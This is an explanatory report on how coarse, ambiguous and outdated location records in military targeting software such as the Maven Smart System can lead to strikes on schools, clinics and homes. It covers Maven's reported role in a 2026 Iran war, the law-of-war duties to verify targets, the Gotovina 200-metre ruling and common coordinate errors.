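# Imprecise, ambiguous and out-of-date location data in military targeting support systems

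## How a location becomes a strike recommendation

A targeting decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends possible targets for military staff, who decide whether to attack them. The software does not release weapons. It works from target records, which are database entries that give each possible target's location, description, function and supporting intelligence. An error in the location carries into everything the software computes from that record, and could lead to an attack on people in a school, hospital or home. These are protected sites, which the law of war prohibits attacking unless they have lost that protection.

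*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes targeting as a cycle that runs from political goals down to the unit that fires, and back again through an assessment of the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six phases, in which the commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, analysts work out which lawful actions could achieve the aim, the commander approves a list in order of priority, units plan and carry out the missions, and staff assess what happened. The US Joint Targeting School (2017) teaches the same six phases under slightly different names.

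### One record, from observation to approval

Take an invented record for a vehicle depot on the edge of a town, in the hands of the US military.

The depot probably first appears in satellite images, years before any war. Intelligence staff combine imagery, intercepted signals and other reports into a database of thousands of possible targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). They also compile the no-strike list of places protected by law or policy, which forces may not attack without special authority. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models therefore label the images first, and an analyst confirms or rejects the labels.

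The location is then entered in the main US target database. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database and gives each location a number, and one agency is responsible for keeping each record current, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff also build an electronic target folder with the evidence that a building is, say, a weapons cache and not a general store, an example from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. Software adds little at this step, even though faster tools depend on the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated successor is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

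A position from a map or an informant's report is too rough for a weapon that steers to a coordinate. A certified analyst therefore measures the depot's latitude, longitude and height from controlled imagery, using a validated tool that also estimates the location error, which is the distance between the recorded position and the true one. The result is a measured coordinate ("mensurated" in military usage). Measuring a building's position does not confirm that the analyst chose the right building. If the record leads the analyst to the school next door, the analyst will produce an accurate coordinate for the school.

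Reviews before a strike should catch errors in location data. In NATO's scheme, intelligence staff first assess the accuracy of the intelligence, a step called quality control. In the next step, validation, operations staff check the target against the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and consider how credible the sources are. A board with legal advisers places valid targets on a list, and staff estimate the harm to nearby civilians before the commander decides. The United States has a further check on the underlying intelligence, called vetting. The Decoder reports that vetting is optional, although one former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

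The depot is now one entry among thousands, and the software contributes most by ranking them. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have it list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and order them by strategic importance within minutes. The ranking takes each site's recorded function as given, so a high rank does not make a site recorded as a depot any more likely to be one.

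A person decides whether to approve a strike. In US operations, that person is usually a three-star commander, or someone more senior for sensitive targets, a former senior defence official told the Post. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

As a last check, human reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something looks odd, they can pass the site to computer-vision software that compares old and new images for changes. This order is a weakness, because the software that is good at spotting changes is used only after a reviewer suspects something, and a reviewer who sees only the latest image has little reason to suspect a change. A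 source quoted by The Intercept (2026) describes a more demanding check that includes corroboration from other intelligence, a look at the target as near to real time as possible, and an estimate of the civilian presence. Corroboration is useful only if it comes from a source that does not rely on the same observation or database as the claim being checked.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which staff plan days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. NATO doctrine still calls for staff to develop and validate these targets, but they must do so in the time available, and commanders may accept more risk for the most urgent ones.

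### The Maven Smart System

The main current example of such software is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to sort through drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over and has built the platform since.

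Maven puts drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly units on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. A yellow box marks each object that a vision model has detected. The user can select one, compare the forces available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. The Post reported that during planning for the Iran war, Maven suggested targets, ranked them and gave precise coordinates for them. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that the system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

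Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. That was slow, but it also meant that people handled each detection several times, and some of them probably noticed problems.

Use of Maven is spreading. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users, and in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

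The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and in its first 24 hours US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS, this was ten times as many as was possible before Maven existed. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to figures in Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

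Many of the 1,000 targets came from lists that analysts had built up over years, so the average of 86 seconds per target over 24 hours understates the thought many of them got. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a more useful comparison from Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. With ordinary working days, that is a fall from about four hours of labour per strike to about 14 seconds. Sankar has a product to sell, and he was talking about planning, not verification. Nobody can verify a location in 14 seconds, so any verification has to happen earlier or in a separate step with its own staff and time. Three people who know the US vetting process told the Post that older Iranian targets may not have received updated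 vetting before the strikes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, so outsiders don't know its error rate.

### What Claude did, and what runs Maven now

Reports differ on the role of Claude, a language model from Anthropic that was built into Maven when the war began. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One agrees with the Times and describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other modules, many of which are older than any language model. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents.

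The bigger claim looks like an error in retelling. The Post's sentence about suggested targets and coordinates referred to Maven, not Claude, and another article in The Decoder puts the suggestions in the hundreds and attributes them to "the system". The figure of roughly 1,000 is the number of targets that US forces struck. The smaller claim is harder to settle because it depends on what counts as suggesting a target. If a model picks a point of interest out of thousands of detections and an officer adds it to a list, that could reasonably be called a suggested target. People familiar with the technology also told the BBC that staff fed Maven's data into Claude and other models for tasks that included identifying potential targets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The dispute matters less for the quality of locations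 than it seems to, because none of these accounts describes Claude measuring a position. Whichever component proposed a site most likely inherited the coordinate from the underlying records and detections.

Maven has since stopped using Claude. Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that its users now had newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources contradict him on the timing, describing Claude as embedded in Maven and still in use at the department until shortly before the Pentagon announced in October that it had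 stopped using it. On 11 October Sankar listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, plus open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said that users who build applications choose the model themselves.

Maven no longer relies on a single language model, which makes it harder to oversee because a safeguard that worked with one model has to be tested again with the next. Many of Maven's prompts and workflows were originally specific to Claude, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. The models could change again, since Anthropic's court challenge to the Pentagon's label was still under way in mid-November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

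### Three questions under one pin

Maven's map, like any other, shows a target as a pin, which indicates where the object is, what it is, and that both are still true. A record can be right on any two of these points and wrong on the third. NATO doctrine treats function and location as separate components of positive identification, while the standards for selecting targets cover timeliness as well as location error.

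Location data are coarse when the source narrows the position only to an area much larger than the object itself. Suppose an intercepted call places a radio somewhere within 300 metres of a crossroads. The database has no field for uncertainty, so a clerk enters the centre of the circle, and the pin lands on a bakery. The software then displays the position to six decimal places of a degree, or about 11 centimetres on the ground, although that precision comes from the number format and not from any observation.

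Ambiguous data don't establish what a coordinate refers to, because it fits more than one thing. In another invented case, a record reads "depot, Station Road", and its pin is at the gate of a compound shared by a depot and a clinic. Even if the position is exact, the pin might refer to the gate, the whole compound or either building.

An out-of-date entry, here called a stale record, no longer matches what stands or happens at a location. For example, an analyst might correctly record a barracks in 2012, but the army sells it in 2019, and by 2026 forty families live there. The coordinates are still accurate, but the building is no longer a barracks. The school in Minab that a US missile hit on the first day of the Iran war stood on land that had once been part of a naval base.

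More precise measurement corrects only imprecise records. It would give the clinic and the flats more exact coordinates without correcting the mistake. Designers have to choose how the software handles an unresolved doubt about a location. It can attach a flag, a warning that the user can read and ignore, or impose a hold, which blocks the recommendation until a named person resolves the doubt.

### Why accuracy raises the stakes

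An accurate weapon hits the coordinate it is given. That accuracy protects the neighbours when the coordinate is correct, but it makes a wrong coordinate more dangerous to whoever is there, because a less accurate weapon might have missed them.

When the recorded location is wrong, a more accurate weapon is more likely to hit the wrong building. Suppose the recorded point is at the centre of that building, which extends 15 metres in every direction, and shots scatter around the point in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along each axis. The chance that a single shot hits the building is 1 − exp(−15²/2σ²), which is about 4% when σ is 50 metres and about 99% when σ is 5 metres. The less accurate weapon still endangers people nearby, since the other 96% of its shots land elsewhere in the neighbourhood. The more accurate weapon puts nearly all of the danger on the people at the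 recorded point, so their safety depends on the record alone.

In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It passed the location to the military, and the airstrike hit the embassy and killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

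## What the law of war requires when a location is in doubt

The law of war requires everyone who plans or decides on an attack to verify the site. They have no general right to assume, as the planners of the Belgrade strike did, that another agency has done so. The main text is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. More than 170 states have ratified it. The United States has not, but most of the rules below still bind it as customary law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a practice because they accept it as obligatory.

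### Applying the duties to a doubtful location

Under Article 48, forces may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52(2) defines these as objects that contribute effectively to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because the definition depends on current circumstances, the sold barracks where families now live is a civilian object, even though the database still carries its old label.

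A coarse location raises a different problem, because it can make an attack on a lawful target indiscriminate. Article 51(4)(a) prohibits as indiscriminate any attack not directed at a specific military objective. The circle around the intercepted radio covers about 28 hectares, which in a town might hold several hundred buildings. An attacker who fires at the centre of that circle has a specific objective in mind but isn't aiming at it, since nobody knows which building the radio is in.

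Article 51(5)(a) prohibits area bombardment, in which an attacker treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. Merging database records can cause this mistake. If a depot and a signals station on either side of a housing block share one entry called "military complex", the software may draw a single outline around all three. The rule applies only where there are at least two distinct objectives, so it doesn't cover a lone radio.

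Article 57(2)(a)(i) sets out the duty that bears most directly on location data. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and is neither a civilian object nor under special protection. For the compound shared by a depot and a clinic, this means establishing which building the record refers to. It isn't enough to confirm the undisputed fact that the army runs a depot on Station Road.

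Article 52(3) does less about location errors than one might expect, although it has attracted more argument. If there is doubt whether a school, home, place of worship or other normally civilian object is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. This rule addresses doubt about how a building is used when the attacker already knows that it is, say, a school. It doesn't quite fit doubt about whether the pin is on the school or on the depot next door. It also doesn't help when an officer sees a clean entry that reads "naval barracks" and has no doubt about it. The verification duty should create that doubt by making someone test the entry.

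The proportionality rule can also fail when location data is wrong. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Staff can weigh only the harm they expect, and they will expect almost none at the sold barracks because they think the people inside are soldiers. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, therefore asks whether the estimate of harm was based on adequate precautions. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, an article on AI and proportionality, argues that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the weighing. If a feasible check would distinguish the depot from the clinic, an attacker who can't tell them apart may not skip it and simply weigh the possible harm to the clinic against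 the depot's military value.

Doubt about location should also affect the order of a target list. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. If two depots offer similar military advantage and staff have confirmed the location of only one, the confirmed depot should normally come first. Software that ranks targets by strategic importance alone would not account for this difference.

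The duties continue after the commander has approved the strike. Under Article 57(2)(b), forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Because the article doesn't limit this duty to planners, it can also apply to a pilot who sees a playground or an analyst who notices a new fence an hour after approval. The analyst, however, needs a way to contact someone who can stop the strike.

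### Hospitals and the duty to warn

A hospital keeps its protection unless someone uses it, outside its humanitarian work, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, under Article 13, the protection ends only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the hospital has failed to heed it. Article 65 sets the same condition for civil defence organisations, such as rescue and firefighting services, and their buildings. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 has a similar rule for civilian hospitals, which binds the United States by treaty because it has ratified the convention.

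These rules work only if the attacker knows that the building is a hospital. If the record lists the clinic as part of the depot, nobody will send a warning, and the staff will have no chance to dispute the accusation or move their patients. Even if soldiers were firing from the building, an attacker could still break the law by omitting the warning. Doubt about whether a coordinate could belong to a hospital is therefore more serious than doubt about whether it could belong to a warehouse.

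### Which rules bind states outside the treaty

A customary rule continues to exist alongside an identical treaty rule, as the Italian judge Pocar notes in an article on how much of the Protocol is custom. A state that has not joined the treaty is therefore still bound by the customary rule. Just Security treats both the definition of a military objective and the precautions in Article 57 as custom. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, agrees that the duties to verify targets and to take constant care are custom, and adds that the United States accepts the general rule of precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law also lists distinction, proportionality, the protection of medical units, and the bans on indiscriminate attacks and area bombardment.

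The presumption for schools and homes has weaker legal support. *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023), by West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, calls the presumption's status in customary law unsettled. They point out that the ICRC study leaves it out of the numbered rules and discusses it sympathetically only in the commentary. The United States has accepted a version of the presumption by treaty, but only for mines and booby traps.

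### What counts as feasible

When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" meant feasible in view of the circumstances and of the information and means available at the time, according to the treaty collection of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Other states have made similar declarations. Under this definition, a platoon under fire is excused if it can't order a satellite image, but a headquarters that has the image in its own archive is not excused for failing to use it.

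Feasibility also depends on rank. Kumar cites commentators who say the duty to gather information extends up the chain of command, because a measure beyond a junior officer's authority may be within a general's. For example, a lieutenant can't order the intelligence agencies to review every old record in a database, but someone in the Pentagon can. According to Kumar, Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Netherlands and France interpret the duty as requiring accurate intelligence before an attack, including on where protected objects are. The US manual puts more weight on good faith and on the information the attacker has.

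The time available to check a location probably matters most. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, whereas a barracks that has stood since 2012 will almost certainly be there tomorrow, and the attacker can often choose when to strike. No treaty sets a maximum age for a target record. Just Security argues that the standard requires, at a minimum, reasonably current data, and that data several years old are hard to defend for a fixed site visible in public satellite images. That seems right, because the longer a site has been on a list, the more chances staff have had to check it.

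### How certain an attacker must be

Verification rarely ends in certainty, and states and scholars disagree about how much doubt may remain when an attack goes ahead.

Supporters of a presumption of civilian status can argue that missing information should count against the attack, because the people in the building can't see or correct the record, while the attacker holds most of the information and can often look again. A presumption also decides the case in which nobody knows anything about a building. Nasu and Watts, who criticize the presumption, report that the treaty's rule on people whose status is in doubt was meant to end the practice of "shooting first and asking questions later".

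Critics of the presumption of civilian use also have serious arguments. W. Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer whose views informed the older US position, wrote that it puts the whole burden on the attacking force. Fighters could exploit it by moving into houses, which would put more civilians in danger. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, the US delegation warned that a soldier risking his life could not be expected to give doubtful buildings the benefit of the doubt. Britain limits the rule to cases of "substantial doubt". These arguments are much weaker for a target list that staff drew up in an office months earlier than for a street fight.

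Other experts prefer a standard of reasonable belief. Under a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, an attacker may strike a normally civilian object only if there are reasonable grounds, on all the information reasonably available, to believe that it "has become and remains a military objective". Commanders can apply this standard in combat, and outsiders can test their decisions by asking what the commander knew, what a check would have revealed, and whether a sensible officer would have reached the same conclusion. The words "and remains" also discourage reliance on stale records, since an observation from 2012 is poor grounds for a belief about 2026. However, the standard does not specify how strong the grounds must be. Ted Richard, a US Air Force colonel, has proposed replacing "reasonable grounds" with a good-faith belief, which would make it easier for an officer who sincerely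 relied on a bad record to meet the standard.

Norway's military manual takes a third approach, which is to weigh the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. This is appealing because attacking a truck that may be carrying a bomb towards a market should require less certainty than attacking a warehouse that may contain spare parts.

Simple arithmetic, which is in neither the Norwegian manual nor the treaty, helps show how such a scale behaves. Let *p* be the probability that the target is military, *A* the loss from failing to strike a military target now, and *H* the harm from striking a civilian one. Striking now looks better than waiting when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* > *H*/(*A* + *H*). The attacker must be more than 99% sure that the target is military if *H* is 99 times *A*, but only more than 50% sure if the two are equal.

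So when almost nothing is lost by waiting, as with most fixed buildings, the scale can be stricter than a reasonable-belief test. But if *A* is large enough, the scale permits an attack on a building that is more likely than not a school, and the attacker is the one who estimates *A*. A sliding scale needs a minimum level of certainty that applies however great the military need, and reasonable belief is a plausible choice.

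For many doubtful locations, the choice of standard makes little difference. If a depot shares a gate with a clinic and will still be there next week, an attack should fail all of these tests until someone finds out which building the record refers to. The choice matters most when the target is urgent and the evidence is mixed.

### The 2023 change to the US manual

The United States changed its position on the presumption in July 2023. Since its first edition in 2015, the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal guidance for its forces, had said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. It describes this presumption as the starting point for a good-faith judgement, and a footnote cautions against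 applying courtroom rules of evidence in combat. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (Articles of War, 2023) that commanders could still make timely decisions in good faith, even in high-intensity conflicts.

Several military lawyers disliked the change. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called it a well-intended mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters. Nasu and Watts objected that the Pentagon had gone further than the treaty, which applies its presumption only in cases of doubt, while the manual seems to apply one from the outset. Michael Meier, a senior army lawyer, maintained that the presumption already reflected US practice. Articles of War's *Practical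 Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* replied that the doctrine he relied on does not require a presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, thought the revisions were significant but created confusion about how to apply them.

The first part of *Practical Concerns* objects that the manual does not specify how much information it takes to overcome the presumption. An old database entry that reads "naval barracks" is information indicating a military objective. On a literal reading, that entry is enough to overcome the presumption, even if the building has been a school for ten years. The protection of the people inside would then depend on whether someone followed the new section on verification.

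### Gotovina and the 200-metre standard

These standards can seem vague, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried to replace them with a number in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general. His forces shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac during Operation Storm in 1995, when Croatia retook the Krajina region from Serb forces.

The trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets and missed, or had aimed at the towns. They assumed that a shell landing within 200 metres of a lawful target had been fired at it, according to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač*. They took shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison, according to tportal's *Gotovina defence* (2011).

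On appeal, all five judges agreed that this was an error. According to ICTY's *Judgement Summary*, the trial judgement did not indicate that any evidence supported a 200-metre margin. SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, reported that three of the five judges then overturned the finding that the shelling was unlawful and acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant, Mladen Markač, on all counts.

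A margin without evidence is worth little because the share of shells that land outside it depends on how widely they scatter. Suppose that gunners aim every shell at a lawful target, and that the shells scatter around it in the same way as the shots in the earlier calculation. The share that lands more than 200 metres away is exp(−200²/2σ²), which is about 0.03% when σ is 50 metres, 14% when it is 100 metres and 41% when it is 150 metres. A shell that landed 250 metres from the target would be strong evidence that the gunners had aimed elsewhere if they were using the most accurate of these guns, but almost no evidence of that if they were using the least accurate. With real artillery, the scatter varies with the gun, the range and the weather.

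A fixed margin can also clear gunners who fired indiscriminately. In a town full of military sites, most shells will land within 200 metres of a lawful target even if the gunners fire at random. It also matters whether the targets could move. The trial judges had relied partly on a finding that the Croatian army could not identify moving targets, such as police vehicles, in the towns. Without that finding, a shell that landed far from any fixed target might have been aimed at a vehicle.

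The two dissenting judges thought that the majority had rejected the standard without replacing it. Pocar, who had written on custom, asked whether the correct figure was 400 metres, 100 metres or zero, according to SENSE. Carmel Agius said that the majority had in effect made the margin infinite. They had a point, since the ruling left later courts with very little guidance. But a poorly supported number was not a sound basis for a 24-year sentence either. A usable margin would have required evidence about the particular guns and how their crews used them.

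Nasu (2025) argues that commanders, who apply targeting law during operations, and outside reviewers, who apply it afterwards, follow different logics. That helps to explain why a distance threshold can be useful in planning but unsuitable for use in court. If a planning rule sends every target within 200 metres of a school to a senior reviewer, an overly cautious threshold does little harm. But a court that uses the same threshold to infer what a general intended may imprison him because his guns were inaccurate.

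Software will create more numerical thresholds like the 200-metre standard. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI pushes the open-ended standards of targeting law towards mechanical and objective ones. Any threshold written into a program needs the support that the 200-metre standard lacked.

### When an honest mistake excuses

It is disputed whether a state breaks the law when its forces take care but still make a mistake. Just Security describes distinction as an objective duty, meaning that the target must in fact be a military objective, whatever the attacker believed. An argument for this view is that a family's protection at home should not depend on the quality of a foreign army's files. The United States qualifies the duty, holding that a reasonable belief held in good faith satisfies it. It argues that commanders can act only on what they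 know at the time, and that a rule they could break despite doing everything right would give them no guidance.

The two views differ less when the attacker has been careless. Failing to take feasible steps to verify a target is a separate violation, so a state that never checked its belief is responsible even if the belief was sincere. Kumar notes that the state then owes full reparation, including compensation. The United States has often made payments without admitting wrongdoing, and Kumar argues that these fall short.

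A mistake excuses much more for an individual. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilian objects. Someone who honestly believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack a school, even if the belief is careless. The Yugoslav tribunal required less in the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, holding that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without justification. Kumar reports that scholars disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and that US military law generally requires a deliberate act.

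A warning on a screen therefore has some legal weight. An officer who does not know that a record is ten years old has made a mistake, but one who reads a flag giving the record's age and approves the strike without a further check has taken a known risk and could be reckless. Deliberate ignorance is a poor defence if a force leaves such warnings out to avoid this liability. Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), points out that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

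Commanders are also responsible for some crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, the mental test for military commanders is whether they knew or should have known of the crimes. Just Security describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard, which the Statute applies to civilian superiors. The difference matters little here because both tests require a crime by a subordinate, and a chain of honest errors may not include one.

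A charge of dereliction of duty is more realistic in the US system. It applies when someone negligently or wilfully fails to perform a duty that they knew of or should have known of. Past practice suggests that even this charge is uncommon. After US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military acknowledged that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It found no war crime, because the strike was not intentional, and imposed minimal discipline.

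### Whether faster software raises the standard

Feasibility depends on the means available, so better tools should raise the standard for the forces that have them. If software can compare a ten-year-old image with last week's in seconds, it is hard to argue that the comparison was not feasible. Bo applies this reasoning to how the software is configured. Targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets to use, and can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. She argues that if outdated data went into such a system, the failure to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

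A force that can produce 1,000 targets in a day may attack at that rate without adding people to verify the targets, then argue that only a quick check of each was feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the speed and scale of attacks planned with AI can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, which examines Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023, argues that these systems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

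There is a real case for quickly striking an enemy's surviving missile launchers in the first hours of a war, because they may fire on cities and every hour spent on checks could lead to deaths. That case does not extend to a building on the same list that has been in the database for ten years. If the attacker sets the pace, the lack of time is its own doing. If that lack of time reduced its legal duties, a force could lower them simply by attacking faster, but Article 57(1) requires constant care throughout military operations.

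Palantir's own figures suggest there is time to check locations. Sankar says the software saves almost four hours of labour per strike. If the military spent one of those hours checking each location, the 50 former planners could check 1,000 locations in two and a half working days. This would delay some strikes, and although most fixed sites could wait, a few targets could not.

The ICRC accepts that decision-support software can help to protect civilians, for instance by recognising protective emblems or alerting forces to people nearby. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, it insists that a human must make the legal judgement on each attack. It also recommends that users never rely on the software's output alone but check it against all other reasonably available intelligence, and that forces deliberately slow down at certain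 points, which it calls tactical patience. These recommendations are not binding in themselves, but the advice on checking other sources is close to what the "everything feasible" rule already requires.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location, and considers verification at each stage. This division is sensible because checking that the model can recognise depots would not show a commander whether the map pin is on a depot or a clinic.

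The software's display also affects which harm a commander can foresee. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that decision-support systems shape what decision-makers are able to foresee, compare and justify. If the screen shows the Station Road record as a single pin labelled "depot", the assessment may leave out the clinic. If it shows every building the record could refer to, the commander has to consider the clinic before approving the strike.

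## Establishing what a coordinate stands for and how far off it may be

Software can show every building that the Station Road record might refer to only if the record explains where its pin came from. The analyst who creates a point can write that down in a minute, whereas someone who inherits the record ten years later may have no way to find out. The first check on a location therefore goes through five questions, in this order:

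1. Who or what produced the point?
2. What method did they use?
3. Which reference system and number format are the coordinates in?
4. What error did the producer state, and at what level of confidence?
5. What does the point mark (an entrance, the centre of a roof or compound, a phone mast, the middle of a town)?

If the record leaves any of these open, the recommendation should go on hold, because every later check starts from the point.

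| Origin | What the point usually marks | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measured coordinate | A chosen spot on a building in controlled imagery | Accurate position of the wrong building |
| Drone or ground observer | The spot the observer aimed at | Errors in the observer's own position, direction or distance |
| Phone location | The phone, or the mast that serves it | Wide error; phone in someone else's hands |
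| Street address turned into coordinates | A spot on the road, or the middle of the street or town | Guesswork between known house numbers; duplicate street names |
| Informant's description | Whatever the listener thought the informant meant | Wrong landmark; no error estimate |
| Text read by a language model | A place name or number in the text | Lost words such as "near"; wrong place of the same name |

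The centre of a compound can be an empty yard or the roof of an unrelated building, such as the clinic on Station Road. Address software that cannot find a house number often returns the middle of the street or town instead, in the same format as an accurate location. Searching the database for unrelated records with identical coordinates can reveal these defaults, because separate buildings never share a position to six decimal places.

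### False precision

The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) defines precision as how closely repeated measurements agree, and accuracy as how close the best estimate comes to the truth. In the guide's example, an analyst can measure an object in an image to the nearest 6 inches even though its position on the ground is uncertain by 100 feet.

A six-figure map grid reference, with three digits for east and three for north, identifies a square 100 metres on each side, usually by its south-west corner. The true location may be up to 141 metres from that corner (100 × √2). If every spot in the square is equally likely, the average distance is about 77 metres. Software that moves the pin to the centre of the square cuts those figures to 71 and 38 metres. If it instead converts the corner to latitude and longitude, it will produce a number such as 33.512746, and later readers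 can't tell from that number that the original reference was to a 100-metre square.

Decimal degrees have the same problem. A step of 0.001 degree of latitude is about 111 metres on the ground. For longitude, the distance shrinks towards the poles, to about 91 metres at 35 degrees north. A latitude rounded to 33.51 locates a site to within about 550 metres north or south, and storing it in a database as 33.510000 does not make it more precise.

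### Mistakes that an error estimate leaves out

The Air Force guide sorts errors into random errors, which scatter measurements around the true value; systematic errors, which shift them all the same way; and blunders, which are mistakes. Statements of accuracy mostly describe random errors.

Small typing errors can do more harm than large ones because they are harder to notice. If a clerk types 33.5172 instead of 33.5127, the pin moves 500 metres and probably stays in the same town, whereas typing 35.3127 moves it 200 kilometres. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, counted in units of the lower place. A reviewer who finds two records that differ by 45 in their final digits should therefore suspect a typing error before looking for a second building.

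Reversing latitude and longitude usually puts the point in an obviously wrong place, but the error is harder to spot where the two values are close. Malatya, Turkey, lies at about 38.35 degrees north and 38.31 degrees east, so the reversed pair is only about six kilometres away. Misread number formats cause less obvious errors. If software reads 33 degrees, 30 minutes and 30 seconds as 33 degrees and 30.30 minutes, the point moves 370 metres.

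Coordinates also depend on a datum, which is a model of the Earth's shape and an origin to measure from. The same coordinates can refer to different places in different datums. In Tokyo, Japan's old datum and WGS 84, which GPS uses, differ by roughly 450 metres. The guide describes the datum as critical and often overlooked. A mismatch shifts every point from one source by a similar amount, so the points keep their pattern and look plausible.

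A grid reference missing its letters is ambiguous too, because the same six figures recur in every 100-kilometre square. A place name alone is also ambiguous. Iran has dozens of villages called Hoseynabad, and translators spell the name in several ways, so a search can return the wrong village or miss the right one. A record needs the district and province, and preferably the name in its original script.

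### CE90 and vertical error

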